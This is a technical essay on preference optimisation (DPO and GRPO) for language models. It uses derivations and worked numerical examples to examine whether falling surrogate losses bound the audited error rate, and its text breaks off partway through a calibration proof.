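# Whether DPO and GRPO guarantee a lower true loss

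## What DPO and GRPO optimise, and what an audit measures

Direct preference optimization (DPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) adjust a language model after its initial training. DPO trains the model on pairs of responses to the same question, where a person or another model has marked the better response. In GRPO, the model answers a question several times, a grader scores the answers, and the update makes answers with above-average scores more probable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback. *DeepSeekMath* (Zhihong Shao and colleagues, 2024), a paper on training models to solve mathematical problems, introduced GRPO.

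A company that deploys a tutoring model wants few wrong answers, and one that deploys a customer-service agent wants few broken rules. These quantities are hard to optimise directly, so developers use DPO and GRPO to improve a surrogate, a quantity that is easier to compute and optimise, in small steps. They hope that improving the surrogate also improves the quantity they care about. Whether it must do so is a mathematical question that requires exact definitions of both quantities.

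### Policies and the distance between them

A prompt is the text a model receives, such as "What is 2 + 2?", and a response is the text it produces, such as "4". A model assigns a probability to every possible response, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The probability of the whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4 make a response with probability 0.2. These products become very small for long responses, so the formulas use their natural logarithms.

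A policy $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the model viewed as a probability distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. Training starts from a fixed reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and measures change relative to it.

The standard measure of that change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. It is the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of the log of the ratio between the two probabilities:

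$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Suppose the reference policy answers "4" half the time and "5" half the time, and training moves the policy to 0.8 and 0.2. The divergence is then 0.8 log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.5), or about 0.193. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, so swapping the two policies in this example gives a different value, 0.223.

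### How the DPO loss comes about

DPO begins with an assumption about how people compare responses, the Bradley–Terry model. Every response has a hidden quality score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and the chance that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

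If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. If one response's reward is higher by one point, its chance is 73%, and if it is higher by three points, its chance is 95%.

Before DPO, developers usually fitted a separate reward model to people's choices and then used reinforcement learning to find a policy that scores well on it, with a penalty for leaving the reference policy:

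$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the reference policy. The penalty keeps the policy's outputs close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

This problem has an exact solution. Rafailov and colleagues prove it in an appendix, and the researcher Nathan Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of a course on post-training, goes through the algebra line by line. For a single prompt, the KL term is itself an average over responses from $\pi$, so the two terms merge into one average, of $r-\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum and gives the average of

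$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{w(x,y)},\qquad w(x,y)=e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

This looks like a KL divergence between $\pi$ and $w$, except that $w$ does not sum to 1 over all responses. Dividing $w$ by its own sum, $Z(x)=\sum_y w(x,y)$, repairs this at the cost of an extra term, $-\log Z(x)$, which does not depend on $\pi$. What remains is a true KL divergence, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only where the two distributions coincide. The best policy is therefore

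$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The optimal policy is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1. If the reference policy gives "4" and "5" a probability of 0.5 each, and their rewards are 1 and 0, then "4" ends up with a probability of 0.73 when $\beta=1$ and more than 0.9999 when $\beta=0.1$.

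Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real model, because the sum runs over every possible response. DPO avoids the problem by reading the solution backwards. Taking logs and rearranging expresses the reward in terms of the policy that is optimal for it:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Now put this expression into the Bradley–Terry model. The rewards of both responses contain the same term $\beta\log Z(x)$, the model uses only their difference, and the term cancels. The probability of a human choice then depends on nothing but two policies, so there is no need for a reward model. The last step replaces the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and fits it to the recorded choices by maximum likelihood. In the resulting loss, each response $y$ has an implicit reward $u(y)$, which is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between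 the policy's and the reference policy's probability of that response:

$$u(y)=\beta\,\big(\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

With $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the difference between their implicit rewards is the margin, $m$, and the loss is an average over the recorded pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\sigma(m)\big],\qquad m=u(y_w)-u(y_l)$$

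The derivation assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the policy can be any distribution. Real annotators and neural networks satisfy these conditions only approximately.

A single pair with made-up log-probabilities shows the loss at work, using the value $\beta=0.1$ that Rafailov and colleagues take as their default.

| Response | Log-probability, reference policy | Log-probability, trained policy | Implicit reward |
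|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | −40 | −35 | 0.5 |
| Rejected | −38 | −48 | −1.0 |

The margin is 1.5. Since σ(1.5) is about 0.818, the loss on this pair is −log 0.818, or 0.201. If the annotator had chosen the other response, the margin would be −1.5 and the loss 1.70.

Before the first update, the policy is a copy of the reference policy, so both implicit rewards and the margin between them are zero. The loss is therefore −log σ(0) = log 2, about 0.693, for every pair and every value of $\beta$, however good or bad the model is.

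Each DPO update raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of σ(−margin). The weight starts at 0.5, when the margin is zero, and falls to 0.18 when the margin reaches 1.5, so pairs that the implicit reward already orders correctly count for less and less. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weight, the model's text could degenerate.

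DPO does not sample from the model being trained. In the original recipe, both responses come from the reference policy and people label them. In practice, developers often reuse existing datasets, and Lambert notes that most of the labels now come from a strong model. Open models such as Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 went through a DPO stage in 2025. Lambert thinks DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one.

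### One GRPO update

GRPO generates its data during training. It simplifies the older proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward. GRPO drops that network and instead uses the average score of several responses to the same prompt.

An update begins with the current policy generating a group of $G$ responses to one prompt. A grader then scores each response. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 and a learned reward model as the grader. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) used the proof checker Lean, which gives 1 to a valid proof and 0 to anything else. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose a group has four responses and only one is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0.

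The next step turns rewards into advantages, which state how much better or worse a response did than its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The mean is 0.25. The squared deviations average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is 0.433. The right answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58.

This calculation has two versions. In *Lecture 4* of the same course, Lambert defines the standard deviation by dividing by $G$, but the accompanying code calls a PyTorch function that divides by $G-1$ by default. Dividing by $G-1$ makes the standard deviation in this example 0.5 and the advantages 1.5 and −0.5. With 64 responses, the two versions differ by less than 1%. *OR Else* (2026), a paper proposing a different policy loss for such training, lists this convention, group size and the diversity of rewards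 among the things that affect the advantage. Implementations also add a small constant to the denominator, because the standard deviation is zero when all the rewards in a group are equal. Every advantage in such a group is zero, so, as He and colleagues point out, the rewards contribute nothing to the update, whether the answers were all right or all wrong.

All tokens of a response share its advantage. For each token, the algorithm forms the probability ratio $\rho$, the token's probability under the policy being updated divided by its probability under the policy that generated the group. A token that goes from 0.50 to 0.55 has a ratio of 1.1. The objective, which GRPO maximises, is

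$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\Big\{\min\big[\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}_{i,t}\Big\}$$

where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in the response. The clip function holds the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, often 0.8 and 1.2. For the right answer, a ratio of 1.1 contributes 1.1 × 1.73 = 1.91. A ratio of 1.3 would contribute 2.25 without clipping, but the minimum caps it at 1.2 × 1.73 = 2.08, and beyond that point a further rise in the token's probability gains nothing. Tokens of a wrong answer reach the corresponding limit once their ratio falls below 0.8. The cap works only in the direction in which the advantage already pushes. If the probability of a wrong answer's token has gone up by mistake, the full penalty applies.

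The last term estimates the KL divergence from the reference policy at each token as $q-\log q-1$, where $q$ is the reference policy's probability of the token divided by the current policy's. *DeepSeekMath* gave this term a coefficient of 0.04. Many developers now omit the term. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, a widely used open implementation, sets the coefficient to zero by default, and its documentation describes this as common practice.

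When the algorithm makes a single update for each batch of responses, as *DeepSeekMath* did, the two policies in the ratio are still identical at the update, so every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. In the group of four, the update raises the log-probability of the right answer with weight 1.73 and lowers that of each wrong answer with weight 0.58.

GRPO now refers to several variants of this rule. Hugging Face's default divides by the total number of tokens in the group rather than by each response's length. Some versions don't divide by the standard deviation, because doing so gives more weight to questions on which nearly all the answers agree. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this bias. With that division, a single right answer in a group of 64 has an advantage of 7.9, while each right answer has an advantage of 1 when half the group is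 right.

### The audited loss

An audit looks at what the model produces. Let $\ell(x,y)$ be a number between 0 and 1 that a trusted check assigns to a response, with 0 for no fault and 1 for complete failure. The audited loss of a policy is the average of that number over prompts and over the responses that the policy itself generates:

$$L(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\ell(x,y)\big]$$

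If the check gives 1 to a wrong final answer and 0 to a right one, the audited loss is the share of wrong answers. The policy that answers "4" with probability 0.8 and "5" with probability 0.2 has an audited loss of 0.2 on that prompt. Benchmark accuracy is 1 minus the audited loss here. The model in *DeepSeekMath* scored 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and 51.7% on MATH, a harder set, so its audited losses were 0.118 and 0.483.

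Policy violations are another case, where "policy" means a set of rules in the everyday sense. The check might assign 1 to any conversation in which a customer-service agent grants a refund that the company's rules forbid, and an intermediate value to a lesser breach. An auditor who samples 1,000 conversations and finds 40 violations estimates the audited loss at 0.04, with a margin of error of about 0.012 either way. The literature on preferences also uses "true loss" for other quantities, such as the share of human choices that a model predicts wrongly, but these are not averages over the model's own outputs.

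The DPO loss is not the audited loss. At the start of training it equals 0.693 whether the model errs on 1% of prompts or 60%. It also changes with $\beta$ even when the model stays the same. In the worked pair above, the trained policy had a loss of 0.201 at $\beta=0.1$. At $\beta=0.5$, the value Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, the same policy has a margin of 7.5 and a loss of 0.0006. Its outputs are the same in both cases, so its audited loss is too.

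More seriously, the DPO loss is an average over pairs collected in advance, and it depends on the policy only through ratios on those pairs. The margin of 1.5 came from a preferred response that rose from −40 to −35 and a rejected one that fell from −38 to −48. If the preferred response had instead fallen to −45 and the rejected one to −58, the margin and the loss would be the same. Both responses would then be less probable, and the lost probability would have gone to other responses, about which the pair holds no information. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) study how often a policy raises the preferred response relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference policy. They point out that high accuracy does not by itself establish that the model generates better responses.

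GRPO is closer to an audit than DPO is, since it scores responses that the model has just produced. If its reward is 1 when the audit finds no fault and 0 otherwise, the average reward is one minus the audited loss on the training prompts. But GRPO subtracts each group's average reward from the individual rewards, so the advantages in a group add up to zero (1.73 − 3 × 0.58 ≈ 0). However good or bad the model is, the objective is therefore zero apart from the KL term, provided there is a single update per batch and every response is weighted equally. In a forum thread titled *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, one participant multiplied the logged KL divergence of 0.00055 by the coefficient 0.04 and got almost exactly the loss the original poster had asked about.

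The loss displayed during GRPO training therefore doesn't indicate the error rate, and any guarantee for GRPO has to concern the quantity that its updates raise on average. Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that, for right-or-wrong rewards, this quantity is an increasing function of the success rate, the probability that a sampled response receives reward 1.

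With graded rewards, the subtraction and division also remove information about how good the group was as a whole. *PROBE* (2026), a paper on auditing agents that use software tools, notes that GRPO's advantages don't change when a group's rewards are shifted and rescaled, while DPO, when trained on pairs made from the best and worst of several scored candidates, uses only which was best and which was worst. Rewards of 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 produce the same advantages as 1, 0, 0, 0. If all four responses break a rule and one breaks it slightly less badly, GRPO reinforces that one with the full advantage of 1.73, and DPO treats it as the preferred response.

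Finally, the reward can disagree with the audit. *DeepSeekMath* trained on a reward model's scores and then reported the share of correct answers, but a response can get a high score from the reward model and still be incorrect.

A developer who sees the DPO loss fall or the GRPO reward rise would want to know whether the audited loss must also fall, and by how much. A useful guarantee would be an inequality that gives a numerical upper bound on the audited loss, computed from the value of the surrogate (the DPO loss or GRPO reward).

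## Three losses that a preference objective might be meant to reduce

To prove that DPO lowers the true loss, researchers have to specify which loss they mean, and there are several candidates. Pair error and ranking error measure how a model treats recorded pairs of responses, while the audited loss measures the responses the model generates.

### Pair error and ranking error

Pair error is the share of preference pairs in which the implicit reward favours the response that people rejected, with a tie counting as half an error:

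$$E_{\text{pair}}(\pi)=P\big[u(y_w)<u(y_l)\big]+\tfrac12\,P\big[u(y_w)=u(y_l)\big]$$

The implicit reward measures change from the reference policy, so a pair counts as correct if training has raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Before training, every pair is a tie, so the pair error is 0.5 for any model. The pair error can't always fall to zero, because people disagree. If 70% of them prefer one of two responses, every model has a pair error of at least 0.3 on that pair.

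Ranking error leaves the reference policy out. It is the share of pairs in which the policy gives the rejected response the higher probability:

$$E_{\text{rank}}(\pi)=P\big[\pi(y_w\mid x)<\pi(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) study ranking accuracy, which is one minus this quantity. They consider it more important in practice than the accuracy of the implicit reward, because a deployed model samples from $\pi$, not from a ratio of two policies. But they do not recommend it as a measure of quality, since a model could learn to classify the recorded pairs very well and still write poor text. Length also distorts ranking accuracy, because each extra token lowers a response's probability and the preferred response is often the longer one.

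Both errors take little data to estimate. Li (2026), in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, calculates that 738 independent pairs are enough to estimate a model's agreement with recorded preferences to within 0.05, with 95% confidence. That precision applies only to the population from which the pairs were sampled.

### One prompt on which the losses disagree

Suppose a customer asks for a refund that the company's rules forbid. The agent can refuse and explain why (response A, with an audited loss of 0), refuse without explaining why (response B, with a loss of 0.1), or grant the refund (response C, with a loss of 1). Annotators compare each of the three pairs equally often and always choose the response with the lower loss.

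| Policy | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Pair error | Ranking error | Audited loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.410 |
| Policy 1 | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.301 |
| Policy 2 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.285 |
| Policy 3 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.125 |

Policy 1 multiplies the reference probabilities of A, B and C by 1.2, 1.1 and 0.725. These factors are in the right order, so its pair error is zero, but it is still more likely to grant the refund than to give response B. Policy 2's probabilities are in the right order, but it has raised B's by a factor of 3.5 and lowered A's, so its implicit reward is wrongly higher for B than for A.

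Policy 3 gets two of the three pairs wrong by either measure, but it has by far the lowest audited loss because it nearly always gives response B, which is almost as good as A. Pair error and ranking error count a mistake between A and B as heavily as one between B and C, although the audited losses of A and B differ by 0.1 and those of B and C differ by 0.9.

If the pair error is zero over every possible pair of responses, the better responses have gained the most relative to the reference policy, so the audited loss can't have risen. But real datasets contain only a tiny fraction of the possible pairs.

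The distinction matters for reading the 2026 papers on whether DPO is consistent, meaning that minimising its loss also minimises the loss it stands in for. Wills and colleagues prove their results for contextual preference accuracy, which is one minus the pair error. They acknowledge that this accuracy doesn't establish better generated responses. *Mind the Gap* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) uses the "true ranking error" of a scoring function, which, despite its name, is also the pair error when that function is DPO's implicit reward. A theorem from either paper concerns the pair-error column of the table and doesn't by itself bound the last column.

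### What comparisons leave open

Better use of the same data can't, in general, yield a bound on the audited loss, even with unlimited comparisons from perfectly honest annotators.

Suppose people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and a response's reward is −10 times its audited loss. On one prompt, the two available responses have losses of 0.9 and 0.8, so their rewards are −9 and −8. People choose the better response with probability σ(1), or 73%. On another prompt, the losses are 0.2 and 0.1, the rewards are −2 and −1, and people again choose the better response 73% of the time. The comparisons have the same distribution on both prompts, even though the first has only bad responses and the second has only fairly good ones.

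The general form of this argument is in the original DPO paper. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt:

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)+f(x)$$

Rafailov and colleagues show that rewards differing only by a constant for each prompt produce the same preferences and, with the KL penalty, the same optimal policy. This is harmless for training, but it means that a reward model's scores have no natural zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls a reward model "not an absolute measurement device" for this reason. Rafailov and colleagues also note that earlier work shifted the rewards to average zero on every prompt.

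Suppose a formula computes an upper bound on the audited loss from comparisons. On the prompt with losses of 0.9 and 0.8, a valid bound must be at least 0.8, because no available response does better. The comparisons look the same on the other prompt, so the formula must return the same bound there, although the loss is at most 0.2. More comparisons don't help, because they come from the same distribution on both prompts.

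Comparisons can bound regret, which is the policy's audited loss minus that of the best available response. A policy that gives each response half the time has an audited loss of 0.85 on one prompt and 0.15 on the other, but its regret is 0.05 on both. But bounding regret requires knowing how strongly people's choices respond to differences in loss, which is the factor of 10 in the example. In the refund example, where annotators always choose the better response, the comparisons show the order of the responses but not how much their losses differ.

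Because the loss scale is bounded, the difference between two losses gives a little information about their absolute level. If two responses are known to differ in loss by 0.9, the better one has a loss of at most 0.1. Small differences give almost no information about the level.

The missing level also causes problems in training. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, point out that a model should imitate both responses if both are good and unlearn both if both are bad, but we can't tell from a preference which case applies. They add rating gaps to the data, which measure how much better the preferred response is. Rating gaps would supply the sizes missing from the refund example but not the level, since the gap would be the same whether the losses were 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1.

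Fixing the level requires judging a response on its own. If the differences in loss between responses are known, only one constant per prompt is missing, so an absolute rating of one response, on the same scale as the audit, determines the losses of all the others. Since the audited loss is an average over prompts, rating responses to a random sample of prompts is enough to estimate it. A verifier, such as a proof checker or a program that tests code, gives an absolute rating to every response it grades.

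A training method may still discard the level. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) extends a DPO-style loss to responses that annotators have individually marked as desired or undesired, but it subtracts the average label from each label. GRPO also subtracts the group's average reward from each reward. In both cases, the developer can estimate the audited loss from the labels, but not from the value of the training objective.

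Guo and colleagues also address a similar-looking gap in the policy, where both responses in a pair can become less probable without changing the DPO loss. They fix this with a penalty that compares the policy with the reference policy over all responses and needs no preference labels. No penalty can determine the unknown constant in the reward, however, because that requires information about quality that the data lack.

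### Win rate

There is a fourth candidate, which has the advantage over pair error and ranking error that it looks at generated responses. Win rate is the probability that people prefer a response from the policy to a response from some opponent $q$:

$$W_q(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim q}\big[P(y\text{ preferred to }y')\big]$$

In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) argue that win rate is the only evaluation that preference data support. They require two things of an evaluation. First, when there is a single prompt and the policy and the opponent each have only one response to it, the policy's score must rise with the probability that people prefer its response. Second, if a policy is a mixture of two others, its score must be the same mixture of their scores. The corresponding rule must hold for mixtures of prompts and of opponents.

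Any policy is a mixture of policies that always give one response, so under the mixture rule every evaluation is an average over single comparisons. This leaves the win rate, or a variant that applies some increasing function to each preference probability before averaging. Pair error and ranking error fail the mixture rule because they weight responses by how often they occur in the dataset, even if the model would rarely produce them.

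Zhang and Ranganath derive two properties from this result that a training objective ought to have. Win-rate correspondence means any improvement in the objective also improves the win rate. Win-rate consistency means the objective's solution reaches the highest possible win rate against a competitor as the penalty for moving away from the reference policy shrinks to zero.

DPO lacks correspondence, as two more policies for the refund request illustrate. The example uses $\beta=1$ and the same reference policy, which is also the opponent. A comparison between identical responses counts as half a win.

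| Policy | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | DPO loss | Win rate | Audited loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 4 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.183 |
| Policy 5 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.091 |

Policy 4 has the better DPO loss but the worse win rate, and it grants the forbidden refund almost twice as often. Policy 5 receives a large penalty for ranking B and C in the wrong order, though it gives either of them only one time in ten.

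DPO does better on consistency, which holds in a regularised form. If choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and the policy can be any distribution, DPO's minimiser is the optimal policy for the penalised reward. As $\beta$ approaches zero, that policy concentrates on the response with the highest reward, which also has the highest win rate. This result applies to the exact minimum, which training stops well short of reaching.

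Chen and colleagues observed such a divergence during training. They ran DPO on Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, and used a GPT-4 judge to compare 500 of its responses with a baseline's. Win rate and ranking accuracy rose together at first. Later, win rate fell even though ranking accuracy and the DPO loss on held-out pairs were still improving.

In theory, optimising win rate directly has both properties. In Zhang and Ranganath's experiments, however, methods that do this performed worse than the theory suggests because they were hard to optimise. For DPO, Zhang and Ranganath recommend using win rate to choose among the versions of the model saved during training.

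The obvious reply to their case is that win rate is relative to an opponent. Policy 1 in the refund example wins 55.8% of comparisons with the reference policy, 30% against an opponent that always gives response A, and 85.5% against one that always gives response C. Its audited loss is 0.301 in all three cases. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) warns that win rates on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 prompts, depend on the reference outputs supplied, so the paper's values aren't comparable with the public leaderboard or with other papers. Zhang and Ranganath show that under the Bradley–Terry model, one policy has the highest win rate against every opponent. The choice of opponent then affects the win rate but not which policy is best.

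Win rate also measures how often a response is better, but not by how much. Policy 3 has the lowest audited loss in the first table but wins only 44.9% of comparisons with the reference policy, because response B loses to A every time, however small the difference.

Zhang and Ranganath's theorem is about what preference data alone can support, so it doesn't conflict with an audit, which adds outside information. The unknown constant cancels from win rate just as it does from DPO's loss. In the example with a factor of 10, a policy that always gives the response with loss 0.8 wins 73% of comparisons with an opponent that always gives the response with loss 0.9. It would win just as often if the two losses were 0.1 and 0.2. If the developer has audited the opponent, however, the opponent's known loss supplies the level that win rate leaves undetermined.

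## Domination and calibration, the two kinds of lemma that link a surrogate to a loss

Statisticians have known for about twenty years how to bound pair error, which gives it an advantage over win rate and the audited loss. Deciding which of two responses people prefer is a binary classification problem, and DPO applies the logistic loss, $-\log\sigma(m)$, to each margin $m$, as ordinary logistic regression does. Classification theory supplies two kinds of lemma for this situation.

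Let $T(f)$ be the average true loss of a model $f$ and $S(f)$ its average surrogate loss, and let $T^*$ and $S^*$ be the lowest values that any function can reach. A domination lemma gives a constant $c$ such that, for every $f$,

$$T(f)\le c\,S(f)$$

A calibration lemma compares distances from the optimum:

$$T(f)-T^*\le g\big(S(f)-S^*\big)$$

Here $g$ is a continuous increasing function with $g(0)=0$, and the two differences are the excess risks of $f$. Domination requires only the value of the surrogate, but it is useful only if that value can get close to zero. Calibration is useful even when the surrogate can't get close to zero, but it also requires $S^*$.

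For DPO, $T$ is the pair error and $S$ is the DPO loss, both averaged over all pairs that the labelling process could produce.

### Domination

The proof takes one pair at a time. The logistic loss can be rewritten as $\log(1+e^{-m})$. If the margin is zero or negative, $e^{-m}$ is at least 1, so the loss is at least log 2. Dividing by log 2 gives at least 1, which is the most that one pair can add to the error count. If the margin is positive, the pair is in the right order and the error is zero, while the loss is still positive. The inequality therefore holds on every pair, and so on average:

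$$E_{\text{pair}}\le\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\log 2}$$

This is a weak bound. At the start of training, when the loss is 0.693, it allows a pair error of 100%. The bound falls to 72% at a loss of 0.5 and to 10% at a loss of 0.069. If all the margins were equal, a loss of 0.069 would mean a margin of 2.64 on every pair. With $\beta=0.1$, the policy would have to raise the log-probability of each preferred response by 26 relative to the rejected one.

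The bound would fail with any smaller constant. If 72% of the margins are just below zero and the rest are very large, the loss is 0.5 and the pair error is 72%, the most the bound allows.

The converse fails because the logistic loss has no upper limit. *Statistical Behavior and Consistency of Classification Methods Based on Convex Risk Minimization* (Zhang, 2004) illustrates this with a biased coin, and the example carries over to preferences. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 people prefer response A to response B. One model predicts A with certainty, and another gives A a 10% chance. The first has a pair error of 0.1% but an infinite loss, because it gave the one dissenting choice a probability of zero. The second has a pair error of 99.9% but a loss of 2.30, so anyone choosing the model with the lower loss would choose the second.

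DPO's margins are finite, but a few extreme ones can have a similar effect. If 1% of pairs have a margin of −100, they add 1.0 to the average loss, more than an untrained model's entire loss of 0.693. A model with a margin of 0.001 on every pair makes no errors but still has a loss of 0.6926. A loss close to 0.693 is therefore compatible with any pair error.

Disagreement between annotators does more damage to the domination bound than its weak constant. Suppose 75% of people prefer the same response on each pair. If a model gives that response a margin of $u$ over the other, its average loss is

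$$0.75\log(1+e^{-u})+0.25\log(1+e^{u})$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\sigma(u)=0.75$, so the best margin is log 3, or about 1.10. A larger margin would reduce the loss on the majority's labels but increase it by more on the minority's. The lowest possible loss is −0.75 log 0.75 − 0.25 log 0.25 = 0.562. This is the label's entropy, a standard measure of how unpredictable it is. Dividing by log 2 gives 81%, so the domination bound cannot fall below 81%, although the best model has a pair error of only 25%.

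| Share preferring the majority response | Lowest possible DPO loss | Lowest possible domination bound | Lowest possible pair error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 0.325 | 47% | 10% |
| 75% | 0.562 | 81% | 25% |
| 60% | 0.673 | 97% | 40% |

The third row is realistic. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites work estimating that more than 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a popular preference dataset, are noisy.

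### Calibration

Calibration theory grew out of the question of why two classification methods, support vector machines and boosting, work well in practice. Finding the classifier with the fewest errors is usually computationally intractable, so these methods instead minimise a surrogate loss that is convex (bowl-shaped). Zhang recounts that researchers mostly regarded this substitution as a computational heuristic. He proved that, for several common losses, including the logistic loss, getting close to the lowest possible surrogate value guarantees that the classification error is also close to its minimum.

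Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, turned this into a general theory. For any non-negative loss $\varphi$ applied to the margin, they construct a function $\psi$ such that

$$\psi(\text{excess error})\le\text{excess surrogate loss}$$

They also prove that no larger function would be valid for all data. For a convex loss that satisfies a calibration lemma, the formula is simple:

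$$\psi(\theta)=\varphi(0)-H\!\left(\frac{1+\theta}{2}\right)$$

where $H(\eta)$ is the lowest average loss on a pair on which a share $\eta$ of people prefer one of the responses. If people split 75–25, putting the responses in the wrong order raises the error on that pair from 25% to 75%, an excess of $\theta=0.5$. The cheapest way to make this mistake is with a margin of almost exactly zero, which costs $\varphi(0)$. So $\psi(\theta)$ is the smallest penalty the surrogate charges for a mistake of size $\theta$. For the logistic loss, $\psi(0.5)$ is 0.693 − 0.562 = 0.131.

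Calibration is easy to check for a convex loss. Bartlett and colleagues prove that such a loss is calibrated exactly when its graph has a well-defined, negative slope at a margin of zero. The logistic loss meets this condition, with a slope of −1/2. So do the squared loss $(m-1/2)^2$ of IPO and the hinge loss $\max(0,1-m)$ of SLiC, two methods related to DPO that Im and Li analyse alongside it.

A loss can dominate the pair error without being calibrated. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a loss equal to $e^{-2m}$ for margins up to zero and $e^{-m}$ above it. This loss is at least 1 on every wrongly ordered pair, so it dominates the pair error with a constant of 1. But its slope jumps at zero. If people split 60–40 on a pair, the loss is lowest at a margin of zero, so even perfect optimisation leaves a tie where people have a clear preference. Every calibrated loss, however, dominates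 the pair error once multiplied by a suitable constant.

### The square-root bound for DPO

Wills and colleagues apply this theory to DPO and prove, in their Theorem 3, that any function that minimises the DPO loss over all pairs also minimises the pair error. This is because the best margin, as in the 75–25 example, is $\log(\eta/(1-\eta))$, which is positive whenever more than half of people prefer the response, so it always puts the majority's choice first.

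Their Theorem 4 covers functions that come close to the minimum without reaching it:

$$E_{\text{pair}}-E^*_{\text{pair}}\le\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\mathcal{L}^*}$$

Here $E^*_{\text{pair}}$ is the lowest possible pair error and $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the lowest possible DPO loss. Wills and colleagues present both theorems as standard results about the logistic loss and claim novelty only for the application to DPO and its interpretation in terms of policies. The same constant, √2, already follows from Zhang's 2004 theorem.

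The proof again starts with a single pair. Let $\eta$ be the share of people who prefer the first response, and let $q=\sigma(m)$ be the share the model predicts from its margin $m$.

The extra error on the pair is at most $2|\eta-q|$. If $\eta$ and $q$ are on the same side of 1/2, the model ranks the pair correctly and the extra error is zero. If they are on opposite sides, the extra error is $2|\eta-1/2|$, which can't exceed $2|\eta-q|$ because 1/2 lies between $\eta$ and $q$. In a tie, $q$ equals 1/2 and the extra error is $|\eta-1/2|$, half the bound.

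The extra loss on the pair is the KL divergence between the true and predicted shares,

$$\eta\log\frac{\eta}{q}+(1-\eta)\log\frac{1-\eta}{1-q}$$

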